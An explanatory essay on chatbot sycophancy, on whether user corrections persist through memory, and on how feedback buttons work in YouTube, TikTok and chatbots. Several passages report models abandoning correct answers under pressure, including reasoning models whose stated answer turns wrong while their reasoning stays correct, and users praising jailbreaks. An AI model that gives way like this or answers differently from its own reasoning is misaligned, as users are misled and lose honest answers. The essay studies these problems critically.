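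Models mostly gave way on puzzles they couldn't solve. They conceded in 35.5 per cent of conversations about problems beyond their ability, and in 3.5 per cent where they could find the answer. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again with maximum reasoning, concessions on the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero. More reasoning is therefore close to a solution for checkable questions, though it slows replies. It can't solve the problem for personal choices, where reasoning won't find the right answer, and much of what people discuss with a companion involves such choices.

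The evidence offers little support for scolding. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, emotional appeals and fallacious arguments moved the models slightly less than plain repetition did. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, two insulting messages had less effect than civil disagreement. No one has run a controlled test of the hours-long quarrels that some companion users described, but these results make it unlikely that the anger was what worked.

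Tactics also do not carry over well from one model to another. When Huang and Zhang's simulated user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38.1 percentage points, but mild doubt shifted them by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts shifted more in response to doubt (21.7 points) than to the opposite opinion (13.1 points). Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift. A user who has learned how to manage a companion may have to relearn it when the company changes the underlying model.

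### Why giving way is not learning

One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees praised AI companions for accepting guidance, unlike some stubborn people. The interviewee said the companions would argue at first, then gradually yield until they agreed completely. The interviewee saw this as the AI being persuaded, but a sycophantic model would yield in much the same way to a user who was wrong.

If a model had learned something from a complaint, the change should depend on whether the complaint was correct, and it should show up in a new conversation. When a model gives way to a user, the change depends little on correctness. In Tran's experiments, a plausible wrong answer from the user displaced many correct ones, and a correct answer displaced many wrong ones. The model changed its answer because the user had supplied one to copy. The chat also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so whatever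 the user achieved stays in the text of that chat.

Apologies are even weaker evidence that a correction has worked. In Lee's tests, the open model OLMo-2 7B began 80 per cent of its replies to the objection with a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers. A model can also change its answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written working stayed correct through eight rounds of pressure and pointed to the right option, while the answer they gave the user changed to a wrong one. This was the most common failure in models that reason well.

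A companion's fluent explanation of why its remark was sexist should therefore count as very weak evidence that it won't repeat the remark. Better evidence would be that the remark doesn't appear when the user brings up the same subject several times in a new chat without the argument in it.

### Whether memory makes a correction last

Users can carry a correction into new chats by saving it as a memory, a custom instruction or part of the character's settings, which deals with the most obvious weakness of scolding. One of the AI companion users who rewrote a character added that it was polite and respected women, and found that it then made fewer discriminatory remarks.

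But a saved correction works only if the model applies it when relevant and ignores it otherwise, and models have had trouble with both.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced *PrefEval*, a test of whether a model keeps following a user's stated likes and dislikes as a conversation goes on. Without a reminder, models did so less than 10 per cent of the time in conversations of only ten turns and about 3,000 tokens. The result is nearly two years old and concerns preferences stated earlier in the chat and not repeated. An app that inserts a saved note each time is in effect giving a reminder, so it should do better.

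Even a standing instruction can fail. Lee gave Qwen3-4B an instruction not to change its answer without a reason. Under pressure, the model abandoned 7.9 per cent of its correct answers without the instruction and 7.3 per cent with it, which is no measurable difference. This was a small model restricted to short replies, so the result may not apply to leading models.

Models can also follow the rule too faithfully. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with stored user preferences on messages to third parties, where social or institutional norms can make a preference inappropriate. Even leading models struggled to tell when to leave a preference out. The models that followed preferences most closely also over-applied them most, and neither better reasoning nor an explicit instruction to be selective fully fixed this.

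The note suggested earlier for the user of the cruel companion, "don't agree with me when I run myself down", could go wrong in this way. It works well when the user is feeling low, but the same user might ask for help with an email admitting to a manager that they missed a deadline through carelessness. A model that applied the note there might soften the admission or argue with it, which would make the email worse. The user could limit the note to private conversations about how they feel, though the results from *BenchPreS* suggest that some models would still apply it too widely.

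Memory may also make a model more likely to give in to a user. Yang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jain and colleagues, which found that context from earlier interaction often increases sycophancy. A companion that has stored a year of someone's opinions has more of them to agree with, so the memory that preserves the person's corrections could also make the companion less likely to tell them when they are wrong, even if they want it to.

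## What dislike buttons did on recommendation platforms

Years before companion apps kept notes about their users, YouTube and TikTok recorded what each person watched and offered buttons for correcting the recommendations. Researchers have tested these buttons repeatedly, helped by an outcome that is fairly easy to count, such as how many horror clips appear after someone rejects one.

### Why watching outweighs a dislike

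A recommender is a program that chooses which few items from a huge catalogue each user will see. It typically makes a shortlist, predicts how the user would respond to each item, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items first. Gizmodo cites a 2021 post in which Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, listed clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes among the inputs.

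YouTube doesn't publish how much weight it gives each input, but an invented example shows why watch time tends to outweigh dislikes. Suppose a video's score is the number of minutes the user will probably watch, minus 20 times the chance that they will dislike it. A gory clip with an expected 6 minutes and a 2 per cent chance of a dislike scores 5.6. A gentler clip with 4 minutes and a 0.5 per cent chance scores 3.9. The penalty would have to rise from 20 to more than 133 before the gentler clip ranked first. Dislikes are so rare that even a large penalty takes little off the score when multiplied by their probability.

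Recommenders also get far more data from watching than from dislikes. Every video produces a watch time, even if the user skips it after a second, whereas users have to press a button to register a dislike. *CoNRec* (2026), a proposal for predicting what people don't want, describes negative feedback as far sparser than positive feedback, though disproportionately important to users' experience. A single dislike is a poor guide to a person's tastes. In *CoNRec*'s data, a user's next dislike covered their main disliked interest only 7 per cent of the time, and their top four 17 per cent of the time. A week of dislikes covered the top four 48 per cent of the time.

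TikTok relies heavily on users' behaviour to decide what to show them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This works for people whose habits match their wishes. Someone who wants to stop seeing gambling clips but can't look away from them gives TikTok some evidence of not wanting the clips and much more evidence of wanting them.

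Mozilla researcher Becca Ricks called this reliance on passive data "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate" in Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. She said platforms could ask people what they want instead of just observing what they do. Observing behaviour is useful, since plenty of people ask for documentaries and then don't watch them. But a platform that offers a button for unwanted videos has in effect asked people what they want, so it should matter what the platform does with their answers.

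### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

Ricks co-wrote Mozilla's 2022 report on the best-known test of dislike buttons. Volunteers installed a browser extension, RegretsReporter, that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. From December 2021 to June 2022, YouTube recommended about 568 million videos to the 22,722 participants.

The extension in Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four of them, pressing the extension's button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a placebo control group, the button sent nothing. The remaining group never saw the button and had only YouTube's usual controls. The placebo group was important because videos similar to a rejected one became rarer over time anyway, and without a control group that decline would have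 looked like an effect of the buttons.

To identify unwanted recommendations, Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. For example, one participant rejected a list of scary horror-film endings and was later recommended a list of scary horror-film openings. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and Mozilla used their judgements to train a model that estimated similarity for the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs.

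Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that all four signals reduced bad recommendations, but none halved them. In the control group, about 2.3 per cent of pairs contained a bad recommendation. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. The assistants judged a set of pairs that over-represented likely matches, so these percentages are better for comparing the buttons than for predicting what any one user will see.

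"Don't recommend channel" was better at its literal task of keeping out the rejected channel. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that videos from that channel made up about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1 per cent for people whose button sent that signal. All the controls worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar next to a playing video. Mozilla suggests that the current video already strongly indicates what will hold the viewer's attention, so feedback has less influence on the recommendations beside it.

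Many participants had already concluded that the controls were weak. Mozilla surveyed 2,757 of its volunteers, and Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports that among those who described using YouTube's controls, 39.3 per cent noticed no effect on their recommendations, 27.6 per cent noticed a change, and 23.0 per cent had mixed experiences. In the mixed group, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos went away and then gradually returned.

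Some people had given up on the buttons and changed their own behaviour instead. One logged out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl adverts so that the adverts would not affect later recommendations. Another avoided a video they wanted to see because they feared that one click would bring recommendations for politically extreme ones. This is a sensible response to a system in which watching a video affects recommendations more than complaining about it, but users keep control only by giving up something they want.

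YouTube rejected the study. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. The first point is partly fair, because someone who rejects one Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau may not want to lose every clip by the same presenter, yet Mozilla could count the next such clip as a failure. Mozilla conceded that one rejection need not suppress a whole topic permanently, and that what people watched afterwards might have justified some of the recommendations.

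The objection is much less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", because users can tell from the label what the button should do. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some users had since searched for the channel and watched it, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

The sample is a bigger weakness. Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that people chose to download the extension, and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's Chrome, which gives Mozilla a business reason to criticise YouTube. Random assignment keeps the comparison between buttons fair, because dissatisfied volunteers ended up in every group. But it doesn't remove the bias from the survey, as Mozilla acknowledged, because people who install a tool called RegretsReporter are not a cross-section of YouTube's audience.

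### Why scripted accounts gave a different answer

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that one of the buttons that did worst in Mozilla's study worked very well. The research, run in August 2022, used 140 scripted accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right), for up to 30 minutes per video. Afterwards, videos on that topic filled 20 to 37 per cent of the top ten places on the homepage, depending on the topic. Each account then tried a single remedy 40 times.

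Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Antitheism's share of homepage recommendations fell from 42 to 2 per cent. The share did not fall when an account only refreshed the page. No remedy had a significant effect on the recommendations next to a playing video, which fits Mozilla's finding that the sidebar responds less.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults about which controls they knew about, and weighted the answers to match YouTube's adult users in the US.

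| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, scripted accounts | US adult users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

Part of the gap comes from how many videos were rejected. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos each on average, on whatever subjects annoyed them. A scripted account pressed "Not interested" every time its one topic appeared, up to 40 times in a row. It also had only 40 videos in its history, so deleting 40 erased nearly everything it had watched. Someone with ten years of viewing history can't erase nearly all of it in an afternoon by deleting one video at a time.

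The scripts were also perfectly consistent and never watched the topic again. Real people do return to topics they have rejected, and Liu and colleagues note that this could have blurred Mozilla's results, as could participants' use of YouTube's own buttons alongside the extension. Finally, Mozilla looked for videos similar to a particular rejected one, on both the homepage and the sidebar, while Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a broad topic filled.

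The scripted accounts therefore show what the button can do for a user who pursues one goal and never lapses. Mozilla's figure is closer to what it does for people using YouTube normally, so it is the better guide for a company deciding how much correction to leave to its users. But the result from Liu and colleagues does rule out the possibility that "Not interested" has no effect at all.

### Whether people find the button

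A feedback button can't help people who don't know it exists. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent of people had not known about "Not interested", and about 65 per cent had not known about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but only 38 per cent of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to get rid of them. Those who did so rated its effectiveness 2.5 out of 5.

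How often people give feedback depends on convenience as well as awareness. YouTube's own controls needed at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button needed one. Participants with Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data noisy. When Mozilla excluded anyone with more than 50 submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The extra button did not measurably reduce how much people watched, so YouTube would have had little to lose by making feedback easier. But only about a third of the participants with the button ever pressed it, even though they had installed an extension for that purpose.

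*Testing user controls with children* (2025) found a similar pattern on a mock video app. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned the trial, in which 2,403 children aged 13 to 17 scrolled through eight harmless videos. The thumbs-down was in plain view and 29 per cent used it at least once, while 5 per cent used "Not interested", which was behind a three-dot menu. Harmless videos gave the children little reason to complain, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to use on a real feed, but the gap between the buttons suggests that children use a control more when they can see it.

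Children in the same trial chose at sign-up whether the app should avoid recommending harmful content. With neither answer preselected, 51 to 54 per cent chose protection, while 69 per cent kept protection when it was preselected. The default thus changed the outcome for roughly one child in six, and none of them had to react to a harmful video first.

### TikTok's button and the return of old habits

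The audit by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest to settling the argument about real and scripted users, because it tested what happens when a scripted user simulates a loss of resolve. The team found a way to copy a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts. They could then treat identical copies differently and attribute differences between the feeds to the treatment, allowing for some randomness.

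Researchers trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting until the topic filled roughly 40 per cent of the feed. In an initial test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for copies of the account that kept watching them, 16 per cent for copies that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked them "Not interested". The last figure is about what a brand-new account would get. In 15 further runs, "Not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten and did no better in five. The button is hard to find because users have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu.

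In the last phase, some of the copied accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if an account that went back then got significantly more of the topic than its twin. Accounts that had skipped the topic relapsed in 11 of the 15 runs, and those that had used "Not interested" relapsed in five. Explicit feedback therefore had a more lasting effect than silent skipping, but renewed watching could override it.

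Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that rejected topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the button. In the experiment, however, the accounts where this happened had also started watching the videos again, so it didn't show that the button's effect fades that quickly on its own. A recommender should respond to renewed watching when people have changed their minds, but someone trying to avoid betting clips may need the earlier instruction to hold even after watching them one evening. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argued in the article that a button that doesn't work as described is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design, and breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded when the article came out.

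Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. Their test accounts had one interest each and never liked, shared or followed anything. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits reproduce poorly and stay valid only for a short time, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. It also cites earlier research in which users' interests and interactions explained only around 30 to 50 per cent of the videos in a TikTok feed. If that still holds, even perfect personal controls would leave much of the feed unchanged.

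### Asking for a feed in words

A dislike button doesn't show what the user disliked, which could be the subject, the presenter or the tone. Mozilla recommended labels that describe a control's result, such as ["Block future recommendations on this topic"], so that people would know what they were asking for.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature now lets users directly choose the topics they're interested in, based on their activity in the app, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, complains that the feature doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later the same month, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reported new features and ways to reach the tool, but these still didn't address some of users' biggest requests. Cooper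 and Zafiroglu's complaint about ChatGPT's feedback forms applies here too, since the company decides which wishes people can express.

Other designs let users describe what they want to see. *Bonsai* (2025) builds a feed for the social network Bluesky from a user's description in plain language. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users type instructions such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the US programme against HIV and AIDS. The app would keep a log of these instructions for users to edit later. If an instruction changed the feed too much or too little, users could adjust it with up and down controls next to it. The aim is to let people's conscious goals override their habit of engaging with "addictive" posts.

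The log would solve a problem with dislike buttons by letting people see what they had asked for and undo it. But Feng (2025), in *PILOT*, points out that users who write requests in sentences still have to specify what they mean and check that the feed reflects it, and that people may prefer a simpler tool even when a richer one gives them more control. "Less politics" could cover a local school closure or a friend's post about her strike. A person may not discover how the system interpreted the phrase until a post they wanted has gone missing, and missing posts are hard to notice.

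### What carries over to chatbots

A recommender keeps a separate profile for each user, so pressing a button can change that person's feed quite soon. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's cruel reply usually has no effect on the same user's next chat, which is less than even the 11 per cent effect that Mozilla found for "Not interested".

A chatbot can act on a typed complaint such as "stop being sarcastic" in its next reply, whereas a scripted YouTube account needed dozens of button presses to clear a topic from its recommendations. But the chatbot's improvement may end with the chat, while the recommender's can last until the user's own viewing undoes it. A saved chatbot instruction resembles the editable log proposed for social media, and it is hard to tell what the words cover in much the same way.

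Recommenders also have something definite to block. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control Mozilla tested, perhaps because a channel has a name that software can look up. A companion chatbot writes each reply from scratch, so it can produce the same contempt in new words. A filter for particular words would miss it, and a filter for meaning would again have to decide which remarks are too similar.

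Users' behaviour can conflict with their stated wishes in almost the same way when they talk to an AI companion. Someone might tell a companion to stop sending jealous messages but answer every one of them at length. A company that measures success by the length of chats would count the jealousy as a success, however often the user objected, and would have some incentive to encourage it. The Mozilla and TikTok audits give good reason to check whether a company follows users' behaviour or their stated wishes before trusting its feedback button.

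YouTube's defence also partly applies to chatbots. Just as a feed that acted on every dislike could become an echo chamber, a chatbot that accepted every objection would abandon correct answers. Some resistance to user feedback is therefore reasonable in both products, provided the company says where it applies.

A careless dislike on YouTube mainly worsens that user's own homepage. When a company trains a shared model on ratings, however, a careless or self-serving thumbs-up can also affect the answers that other people get, and they can't undo it.

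## How much feedback users give and what it says

Most answers get no thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users reveal much more about what they thought of an answer in their next message, but the company has to work out which messages contain a judgement and whether that judgement is right.

### How rarely people press the buttons

Google's programmers ought to be good at reporting faults, but they rarely rate replies from Cider Chat, an AI assistant in the company's internal programming software that has thumbs buttons for every reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a random sample of 372 users who had each made more than ten requests. These users had about 6,300 conversations containing some 36,000 turns, each made up of a user's message and the reply to it. They rated about 200 replies, which is 0.6 per cent of the turns, in 2 per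 cent of the conversations.

Nam and colleagues think people have too little reason to interrupt their work to give feedback. Meta's users react to even fewer replies, roughly 0.1 per cent. Most ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had used the thumbs buttons, but this is compatible with these figures because someone who has pressed a button once counts as having used them.

Whether such sparse ratings are enough depends on how many replies the product generates. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a cruel remark, and users rate those replies as rarely as the programmers rated theirs. The company would get one rating of a cruel remark for every 1.7 million replies. People probably rate insults more often than blocks of code, but even at ten times the rate, it would take about 170,000 replies to get one rating. ChatGPT would generate that many very quickly, but a small companion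 app could take a long time.

### What people write instead

Nam and colleagues also looked for implicit feedback in the same logs. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate the sentiment of every message that followed a reply, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Programmers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as anger, so they added a step that separated the programmer's own words from the computer output and rated only the programmer's words.

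The method classified about 7 per cent of all turns as negative (for example, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"), 1 per cent as positive and 75 per cent as neutral. The rest were opening messages, with no earlier reply to judge. The method found a judgement in 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons recorded.

These judgements are less certain than a button press. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, the model's label matched theirs for 75 per cent of messages overall and 85 per cent of negative ones. Ratings and sentiment scores were significantly related, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral score. Both methods measure how the user felt about the answer. As Nam and colleagues point out, a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

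Complaints outnumbered praise by seven to one, probably because users who say what is wrong may get a better answer, while satisfied users already have what they came for. Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Users with more negative sentiment in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, and many other things affect whether people keep using a tool. Still, a company that relies on feedback may gradually lose its critics and mistake the drop in complaints for improvement.

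### What counts as a complaint

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains chats that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT, mostly for everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from a site where people try out and compare models.

Liu and colleagues used five categories of feedback from an earlier paper by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). One is positive, such as "Great job!", and four are negative:

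- Rephrasing: the user makes the same request in different words.
- Making aware without correction: the user says that the answer is wrong and leaves it there.
- Making aware with correction: the user also says how to put it right.
- Asking for clarification: the user asks for information that the answer left out.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, a method they call dense annotation. Earlier annotators had labelled only some of the messages in each conversation. Feedback was very common. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained some, as did 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and the share was higher in later messages. Nearly all of the feedback was negative.

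"Negative" is a broad category here, however. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The y-axis had no label, so the first answer fell short in a sense, but the user may have thought of the label only on seeing the plot. A company could use this message to improve its charts, but it would be a mistake to count it as a user correcting bad behaviour.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of another collection of chat logs, also recorded what dissatisfied users complained about. Half of the complaints were requests to revise the answer or repeats of the same question, 19 per cent pointed out factual errors and 7 per cent concerned style. None of the nine categories of dissatisfaction covered offensive or harmful replies, so the data reveal much less about these than about disappointing answers. An objection to a sexist remark, for example, would probably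 have been counted as general "negative feedback", which made up 10 per cent of the total.

People also let many errors pass. *Naturally Occurring Feedback* reports that in a random sample of 100 conversations with an older chatbot, annotators had marked 48 errors but users gave feedback only 11 times. The feedback rate was more than twice as high in the newer LMSYS conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the increase to people talking more naturally to better models and expecting more of them.

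### Why the counts range from 4 per cent to nearly 90

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback as evidence that people rarely give feedback, with feedback in only 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 4 per cent. But in the WildFeedback paper, Shi and colleagues searched 148,715 WildChat conversations in which the user had written more than once, and found feedback in 12.8 per cent of them.

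Much of the difference arises because the percentages have different denominators. Most WildChat conversations consist of one question and one answer, so the user never writes a second message that could contain feedback. Including these conversations makes feedback look rarer. The choice of denominator doesn't explain the whole difference, because the original paper counts about 19,000 conversations with feedback, roughly half the number that Sharma and colleagues cite.

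Even 12.8 per cent is far below what Liu and colleagues found in the same collection. Part of this gap is due to missed complaints. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and in a check on 50 conversations it caught only 48 per cent of the messages in which human annotators saw dissatisfaction. The definitions also differ, since Liu and colleagues always count a request for more information as negative feedback and Shi and colleagues do not necessarily do so.

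The choice of conversations probably matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues describe their 34 WildChat conversations as a random sample, but all 34 had a second user message and 30 had a third. Most WildChat conversations are single questions, so a random draw would almost never produce this result, and the sample must have excluded them. Their LMSYS conversations came from a set that earlier annotators had marked as containing feedback. Long conversations also tend to contain more complaints, partly because complaints make them longer. Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4 on 50 conversations that were more than twice as long as average. The published error rates imply that people saw dissatisfaction in about 30 per cent of the messages in those conversations.

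| Who counted | What counted as feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns |
| Nam and colleagues | Positive or negative wording in the next message | 8% of turns |
| Sharma and colleagues, citing WildFeedback | A comment on an answer | About 4% of all conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction that GPT-4 detected | 12.8% of conversations with more than one user message |
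| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | Any of five kinds of feedback, labelled by hand | 58% of second messages |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | Any of five kinds of feedback, labelled by hand | 88% of second messages |

The first row is the relevant one for a company that plans to train on button presses. The last two are relevant to a company that can analyse whole conversations, but they cover only users who stayed long enough to write a second message. None of these counts comes from a companion app, where people may complain more often or in different ways. The companion users who argued with their chatbots for hours would have produced a lot of implicit feedback but may never have pressed thumbs-down.

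### Praise for the wrong answers

Praise is rare, but Liu and colleagues found reasons to be wary of it. They took 1,000 user requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each collection, and scored them with Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

Users in the conversations studied tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Some LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. A company that treated this praise as a sign of a good response would train its model to break its safety rules more often.

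In LMSYS, requests that led to praise scored lower on a scale of prompt quality than random requests did (0.18 compared with 0.31). In WildChat they scored slightly higher (0.33 compared with 0.31), perhaps because users there were praising good answers to demanding questions. The same words of praise may therefore mean different things in LMSYS, which comes from a site for testing models, and in WildChat, where people mostly wanted help.

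The size of these differences is uncertain. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise, and when they tested it on their densely annotated conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as positive actually were. Such mistakes would shrink any measured difference between the groups, so the link between praise and toxic requests could be stronger than measured. They also make it risky for a company to collect praise automatically and train on it.

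Most complaints were about poor answers rather than refusals. Models refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases in every group, and no more often before complaints than before praise.

### Whether a complaint leads to a better answer

Liu and colleagues next tested how useful the complaints were by using a reward model to compare the answer the user had complained about with the chatbot's next answer. The newer answer won 58 per cent of the time in LMSYS, where most replies came from Vicuna-13B, a fairly weak open model, and 74 per cent of the time in WildChat, where the replies came from 2023 versions of GPT. Chance would give 50 per cent, so complaining helped, but not much in LMSYS.

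Those figures apply when the reward model was given both the original request and the complaint. When it was given only the request, the revised answer won just 25 per cent of the time in LMSYS and 29 per cent in WildChat. The revised answers may have suited the complaint at the expense of the original request. They may also have been incomplete on their own, since a reply that only supplies the missing label makes little sense to someone who hasn't seen the plot.

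The researchers then gave the same requests to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, either with the complaint and the rejected answer or without them. The answers written with the complaint did no better, winning 48 per cent of comparisons in LMSYS and 44 per cent in WildChat, even when the reward model was also given the complaint. By this measure, switching to a stronger model improved the answers more than including the user's complaint did.

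Finally, they used GPT-4o-mini's answers to train two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people for the purpose. WildBench uses real users' requests, which are about five times as long and more complex. The scales differ, but higher is better on both. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
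|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers written using the content of users' complaints gave the best scores on short questions but the worst scores of the three training methods on long ones. With LMSYS data, too, both models scored lower on WildBench after training on these answers than after training on answers written from scratch. On MT-Bench, using the complaints gave Vicuna its best score but did not help Mistral further. Liu and colleagues suggest that users with vague requests complain about things they never asked for, so a model trained on their complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes. That could help with short questions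 but hurt when users have already described exactly what they want in a long request.

They also tried a cruder method, which encourages replies that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints. With it, Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench but fell on WildBench, from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They think the automated judges are at fault. To test this, they planted errors in good answers, so that they knew what needed fixing. In one example, they removed the condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that it would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6 per cent of the planted errors when it received feedback and 86.3 per cent when just asked to improve the answer. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B,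 the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 per cent.

They then picked out the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. It chose the correct one 81 per cent of the time for Qwen's answers but only 55 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash's. When a strong model can't find an error without help, another strong model often won't notice it either. This is a serious problem for any company that uses one model to grade another, because the grader may miss the improvement in the cases where the user's complaint was most needed.

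The planted errors make this fairly convincing, and human checkers largely agreed with the judgements of whether each error had been fixed. But it only partly explains the results of Liu and colleagues. GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks, so a grader that overlooked corrections should have hidden the benefit on MT-Bench too, unless corrections are much harder to spot in answers to long requests. Together, the two papers suggest that a complaint often contains real information about the answer it follows, but that turning thousands of complaints into training data can easily lose that information or apply it where it doesn't belong.

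### When half the thumbs-downs are aimed at right answers

Even a company with plenty of ratings can be misled by who chooses to give them. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 50,000 are wrong, and users give 2 per cent of the wrong ones a thumbs-down. Another 100,000 are right but unwelcome, such as telling someone that their business plan will lose money, and users give 1 per cent of those a thumbs-down. The rest get no thumbs-down.

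The 50,000 wrong answers get 1,000 thumbs-downs, a rate of 2%, and the 100,000 right but unwelcome answers also get 1,000, a rate of 1%. Half of the thumbs-downs go to right answers, even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to get one. Training a model to avoid whatever drew a thumbs-down would discourage honesty as often as error. The other 49,000 wrong answers get no thumbs-down.

Collecting ten times as many ratings would give 10,000 thumbs-downs for wrong answers and 10,000 for unwelcome truths, so half the complaints would still be about correct answers. Improving the model would raise that share. If the company instead halved the number of wrong answers and changed nothing else, wrong answers would draw 500 thumbs-downs and unwelcome truths 1,000, so two-thirds of the complaints would be about correct answers.

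The same ratings are much more useful to a company that checks them. If its staff read all 2,000 answers with a thumbs-down, they would find 1,000 real errors, compared with about 100 in 2,000 answers chosen at random. This supports OpenAI's view of feedback as evidence to interpret, and it is a good argument against training directly on the ratings.

Selection bias also distorts a company's idea of how well its product is doing. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe ratings as "missing not at random", because whether someone rates an answer depends partly on how good it was. They cite a real product in which 34 per cent of the feedback was positive, although they put the true share of satisfactory answers at 83 per cent. For both figures to hold, dissatisfied users must have been more than nine times as likely to leave feedback as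 satisfied ones. The 83 per cent is an estimate from an earlier publication describing the same method, so the example shows how large the error could be but doesn't prove that it was that large.

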